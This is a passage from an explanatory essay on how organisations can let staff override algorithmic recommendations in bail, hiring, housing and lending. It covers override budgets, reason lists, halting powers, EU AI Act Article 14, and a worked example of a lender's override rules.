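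The rule makes the wrong decision in its half of these cases, which is a serious drawback. But if the rule decides a share χ of cases, it needs to favour one report by only (1 − χ)/χ, or about 0.01 when it decides 99 per cent of them. Iakovlev concludes that full automation is never the best protection against the worst case, although the share of human decisions can be tiny. The benefit may be modest. In an invented insurance example, his best mechanism raises the insurer's payoff by about 10 per cent compared with ignoring applicants, whereas the gain could be 30 per cent if applicants cooperated.

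The result depends on assuming that applicants don't all send the same report, which Iakovlev accepts his mechanisms can't prevent. Real lenders can also ask for payslips, which are harder to invent than answers on a form. In the model, cases go to a person at random, so the argument supports sending a small random sample of cases to staff, but not letting staff override whichever recommendations they dislike.

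### A fixed list of reasons

An organisation can allow overrides only for reasons it has approved in advance, such as an error in the record or a decisive fact that the model doesn't use. Like Meehl's broken leg, the best reasons are facts that somebody else can check and that nearly settle the outcome. A list of approved reasons works well when most good overrides come from a few known gaps in the model.

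A list of permitted reasons for overrides fails when the reasons are vague. Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation by saying "flight risk", a reason that might fit almost any defendant. Staff soon learn which phrases nobody questions, so each reason needs supporting evidence, such as the corrected record. A list also can't cover unforeseen problems. An "other" category solves this only if a second person has to approve its use. Otherwise, it will become the most common reason. A reason should come off the list once the model includes the fact behind it.

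### A cap, a budget or a required average

*Selecting Applicants* (Frankel 2019; published in *Econometrica* in 2021) finds a better way to limit a hiring manager than the obvious one, a cap on the number of exceptions. In the paper, a firm fixes the number of people to hire and wants the best ones. It sees each applicant's test score, while the manager also forms a private impression in an interview. The manager cares about quality but also has personal likes and dislikes.

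When the manager prefers one applicant to another with the same score, the firm can't tell whether she has spotted quality or just likes the person. In the main version of the model, all these quantities follow bell curves. Let η be how much her estimates of quality vary among applicants with the same score because of what she learned privately, and σ² how much her likes and dislikes vary, both measured as variances. If she rates one of these applicants a point above another, that applicant is worth on average

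η/(η + σ²)

points more to the firm. If information and bias vary equally, her extra point is worth half a point. The firm should therefore let her impression count, but for less than she would like.

It can do this by letting her hire anyone she wants, as long as the average test score of those she hires is high enough. Suppose the required average is 70 and she has four jobs to fill. She can hire someone who scored 45 if the other three scored 75, 78 and 82. Under a cap on the number of exceptions, choosing a 69 over a 70 would count the same as choosing a 45 over a 90. With a required average, a larger exception leaves less room for others, so she has a reason to save large exceptions for applicants who really impressed her.

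The required average should be higher when the test is more accurate, the manager knows less or her biases are stronger. If the firm is unsure only about how biased she is, it should set one average and hold her to it. If the firm is unsure how much she knows, it may do better to set a lower minimum, because a manager who knows her impressions are weak will follow the test more closely than the minimum requires. Frankel assumes a very large pool of applicants, but in his simulations with 12 to 96 applicants, the minimum still achieved most of the possible benefit.

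A required average suits hiring better than bail, because a court can't jail one defendant to make up for its leniency towards another. The average also doesn't show why the manager made each exception, so she could meet it while consistently favouring one group.

A budget limits how many overrides someone can make over a period. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a well-meaning caseworker would spend one. In each of T periods, two households need the same place, and the standard rule gives it to the needier one. The caseworker can see whether the other would benefit more, and can override the rule up to K times. The value of an override is the difference in benefit. With τ periods and k overrides left, she should use one now only if its value is at least

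V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods. This difference is what she gives up later by having one override fewer.

With two periods and one override, the threshold is the average value of an override in the second period. Suppose half of all periods offer no gain and the rest offer a gain of 2. The average is 1, so she should take the first gain she sees. Suppose instead that 50 per cent of periods offer no gain, 40 per cent offer a gain of 1 and 10 per cent offer a gain of 16. The average is 2, so in the first period she should pass up a gain of 1 and wait for a possible 16. Multiplying every gain by ten would change neither decision, because the threshold would also rise tenfold. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions. The decision depends on the shape of the distribution, and in their examples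 rare, very large gains make waiting worthwhile.

The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. The caseworkers had no scoring tool at the time, so the researchers inferred a standard rule by fitting a small decision tree to past placements, and counted each placement that departed from the rule as an override.

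Overrides varied with the available space. When departures from transitional housing in the previous week were one standard deviation higher (4.4 more), the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the inferred rule were 19 per cent lower. The odds of any override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Using more overrides early in the week fits the theory if the gains from them are fairly uniform, but Monday's cases may instead differ because some households have waited all weekend. Pokharel and colleagues accept that they can't separate these explanations.

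Neither the theory nor the data shows that an organisation should impose an override budget. In the model, the caseworker sees every gain perfectly and never makes a harmful override, so a budget can only reduce the total benefit. The St. Louis records don't show which overrides helped. A budget is useful when staff make too many overrides but can tell their strong reasons from their weak ones. If they are as confident about bad overrides as about good ones, a budget just reduces both. It also fails when problems come in clusters, since staff might use up a month's overrides in one morning correcting for a fault in the model.

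Budgets and required averages both link decisions, because an exception in one case leaves less room in the next. McGovern and colleagues find that linking decisions brings no benefit in the worst case if the principal knows nothing about how cases are distributed or related, at least when the principal and agent disagree in a similar way on each decision. An organisation entering an unfamiliar market may therefore do as well with a separate limit for each decision.

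### Overrides for people with a proven record

Another option is to let only some people override. This suits work in which some people are consistently better at overriding than others, and in which they handle many similar cases and soon find out the results. Angelova and colleagues found consistent differences among bail judges, but the better judges overrode the table about as often as the others, so a court would have to select them by their results.

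Choosing who may override the model is risky when each person has only a few past cases. Suppose 100 loan officers each make 50 overrides, and overriding is worthwhile only if at least half the overrides are right. If every officer's true success rate is 45 per cent, about eight will be right in at least 56 per cent of their cases by luck. An organisation that let those eight override would lose money on their decisions. With 500 overrides each, almost nobody would reach 56 per cent by luck. The organisation should therefore choose people using one set of cases, check them on another, and review their permission whenever the model changes. Newcomers also need a way to qualify, such as recording the overrides they would have made.

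### Observations as inputs to the model

Staff can also give the model information, which a formula then weights. This lets them influence every decision without being able to override any. The approach works best when staff often notice something useful but weigh it inconsistently, like the radiologists whose opinions would have improved a forecast but who made poor overrides.

The way an organisation asks people for information the model lacks can affect the quality of the predictions. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, compares asking people for their own forecast with asking them how much to adjust the model's forecast to allow for that information. The paper proves that asking for the adjustment leads to better predictions when people are inconsistent in using facts the model already has, and experiments with students and online workers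 supported this.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose private facts move the true outcome by an amount with a variance of 4. The person's handling of the recorded facts adds noise with a variance of 9, and her handling of the private facts adds noise with a variance of 1. Her forecast contains both kinds of noise, for a total of 10, while her adjustment contains only the second. If the model gives the best weight to whichever one it uses, the unexplained variance is 4 × 10/14, or 2.9, with her forecast and 4 × 1/5, or 0.8, with her adjustment. The adjustment's advantage disappears if she handles the recorded facts with perfect consistency, and it will be smaller in practice if she can't keep the two kinds of fact apart.

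This method needs enough past cases to estimate the weights, so it can't weight a fact that appears once in ten years. Staff may also exaggerate once they realise the formula discounts what they report. Having them record their observations before they see the recommendation makes it harder to exaggerate.

### Free override

The loosest option lets anyone override any recommendation. It makes sense when staff see important facts in many cases, when they correct more errors than they introduce, or when payoffs differ so much between cases that nobody can write them down. It fails in all the ways that audits in courts, hiring and inspections have found.

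Some organisations allow overrides mainly so that staff will accept the model. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) notes that people generally prefer to keep control of decisions, and the bicycle experiment showed that they accept a model more readily if they can adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that even slight adjustments were enough, and that allowing larger ones made little difference. An organisation that wants acceptance can therefore allow only small adjustments.

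Small adjustments don't protect against the model's worst errors, and larger ones may not either. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova let 292 people choose between predictions from an algorithm and an equally accurate person. Being able to adjust the prediction made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm. But they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, and the option to adjust lowered overall accuracy.

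Better-designed advice can make free override safer. In the hiring game run by McLaughlin and Spiess, players got 81.6 per cent of decisions right with advice aimed at applicants they were unsure about, 76.2 per cent with the advice that was most accurate by itself, and 69.5 per cent with no advice. They got 78.8 and 80.1 per cent right with two other versions, which gave no recommendation for some applicants and left players to decide for themselves. One of these should have produced nearly perfect results if players had used it ideally, but it did no better than the simpler advice. Of the 961 players who received recommendations, 376 misunderstood something about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among the rest. An organisation that withholds recommendations in some cases therefore has to explain what a missing recommendation means.

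### Authority that does not depend on accuracy

A person may need the authority to override a model even if their overrides don't improve its forecasts. One reason is that people affected by a decision should be able to challenge it, which requires someone who can change the result. Liu and colleagues observe that the people who make institutional decisions can act on a prediction, while those subject to them can only respond, appeal or contest. An appeal differs from an ordinary override because the applicant has pointed to a possible mistake and may supply new evidence, so a bank's officers could handle appeals well even if they make poor overrides on their own initiative. But appeals help only those who make them, so other decisions still need checks.

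A second reason is that an organisation may want a named person to answer for a decision, but the person who signs off on it may not control it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If a system chooses the options and describes their advantages, it can gain real authority while a manager keeps the formal kind. A loan officer with two minutes per file and no access to the original documents can't fairly be blamed for the model's errors. Responsibility belongs with the people who chose the model, set its cut-off and decided how much time officers would have.

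The third reason is that an entire model can perform poorly. Liu and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. A hospital with such a tool needs someone who can switch it off or have it corrected, and overriding its alerts one at a time would be a poor substitute.

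Stopping a model requires different evidence from overriding it in a single case. Suppose a lender expects 50 of 1,000 new loans to default, and 100 do. Chance would usually move the number by about 7 either way, so 100 defaults are overwhelming evidence that something has changed, though no single loan would have shown it. Someone who is bad at guessing which borrowers will default can still see the change in the totals and stop the model.

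Evidence that routine overrides often do harm therefore doesn't count against the power to halt a system, but it doesn't show that people will use that power well either. An organisation has to test that separately, by agreeing in advance what would trigger a halt, naming who can order it, and practising the switch to a fallback. With AI systems that act on their own, the halt must also take effect quickly. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish controls on the data a system can reach from controls on its actions, which have to work at the moment it acts.

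### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers both powers. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and to stop the system safely.

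These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, so a complete ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with it. But it doesn't require frequent overrides. A firm has a better case if it limits routine overrides to certain reasons and lets a trained senior person set aside any recommendation. Separately, when a firm makes certain important decisions entirely by automated means, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, usually gives the person affected the right to ask for human intervention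 and contest the result.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift blame onto the staff who use it. Green proposes requiring government agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

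The evidence on routine overrides supports Green's first point, since many reviewers make results worse. It is weaker support for dropping the legal right to override, because that right is also used for appeals and emergencies. His demand for evidence suits Article 14 well, because a firm could satisfy the article's wording with an override button that nobody uses properly, and only a test would reveal the problem.

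### A lender's rule, worked through

A hypothetical European lender receives 10,000 applications a year for personal loans of the same size. A repaid loan earns €400 and a default loses €3,600, so a loan is worth making if its chance of default is below 10 per cent. The lender has a model that predicts default, and its officers can override any recommendation.

The lender first checks whether the decision is prediction-focused. It gives its officers 40 old files with the chance of default attached, and they agree on 37 of them, so their everyday disagreements are mostly about forecasts. The lender also records defaults, and it knows how a refusal affects its own result, because an applicant who gets no loan can't default.

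Next, the lender compares the model with its officers at the same approval rate, using decisions from before the model arrived. Officers had received applications by rota, so lenient and strict officers saw similar ones. For every 1,000 applications, lenient officers made 800 loans, of which 80 defaulted, and strict officers made 700, of which 63 defaulted. The lender takes the lenient officers' 800 loans, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 100 that the model rates riskiest. The remaining 700 include 49 defaults, 14 fewer than the strict officers had, so using the model would have saved €56,000.

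It then calculates how often overrides must be right to be profitable. Approving someone the model would refuse gains €400 if the officer is right and loses €3,600 if not, so more than 90 per cent of these overrides must be right. Refusing someone the model would approve reverses the gain and loss, so more than 10 per cent must be right. Officers also spend €10 worth of time reviewing each file and override 5 per cent of recommendations, so each override has to cover €200 of reviewing, which raises the two thresholds to 95 and 15 per cent.

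A year's log contains 500 overrides, each with a reason. In 200 of them, officers refused someone the model would have approved, so the lender couldn't see whether that person would have repaid. To find out, it chose half of these cases at random and made the loans anyway, after excluding any with signs of fraud or unaffordable repayments. The figures for refusals below are estimates from that half.

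| Officer's decision and reason | Overrides | Share right | Gain or loss before reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, error in the record or new document | 60 | 98% | +€20,000 |
| Approve, good impression of the applicant | 240 | 82% | −€80,000 |
| Refuse, job contract about to end | 60 | 40% | +€72,000 |
| Refuse, bad impression of the applicant | 140 | 6% | −€24,000 |

Together, the overrides lose €12,000, and reviewing all 10,000 files costs another €100,000 in staff time. Two of the four kinds of override are clearly worth having. The default rate for bad impressions is below 10 per cent, but that could be chance, since it comes from only four defaults among 70 loans.

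The lender looks for causes before it changes the rule. Approvals based on good impressions cluster in the last week of each month, when officers are trying to meet a target for the number of loans. That target gives them a goal other than repayment, so the lender replaces it with one based on repaid loans. The model had predicted that 20 per cent of the borrowers approved on good impressions would default, and 18 per cent did. The officers' impressions may contain a little information, but not nearly enough to justify an override.

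The new rule combines several of the options. Officers can override for an error in the record, a new document or a contract about to end, and must attach the evidence. They open a file only when one of these comes up, which happens about 1,000 times a year and costs €10,000 in officers' time. If the same good overrides continue, they bring in €92,000, for a net gain of €82,000 instead of a loss of €112,000. One of the 60 approved borrowers defaulted, and six defaults would have been enough to wipe out the gain. The lender also starts recording when each applicant's contract ends, so that the next version of the model can use the date and officers no longer need to.

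Officers who meet an applicant score their impression from 1 to 5 before they see the recommendation. The score has no effect at first. After a year, the lender will test whether it improves the forecast. If it does, a formula will set its weight. Staff also use the full documents to decide 100 randomly chosen applications a year, which gives the lender a regular check on what applicants report.

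Refused applicants can appeal to a senior officer, who can correct the facts and change the decision. The same officer can override any other recommendation by giving written reasons, because the lender's system assesses individuals' credit and so will be subject to Article 14 from December 2027. The head of credit can halt the model. Normally, 20 of every 1,000 new borrowers miss their first payment, and the number rarely exceeds 30 by chance. If it reaches 35, the lender returns to its old points table until it finds the cause.

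The lender will run the trial again whenever it installs a better model.
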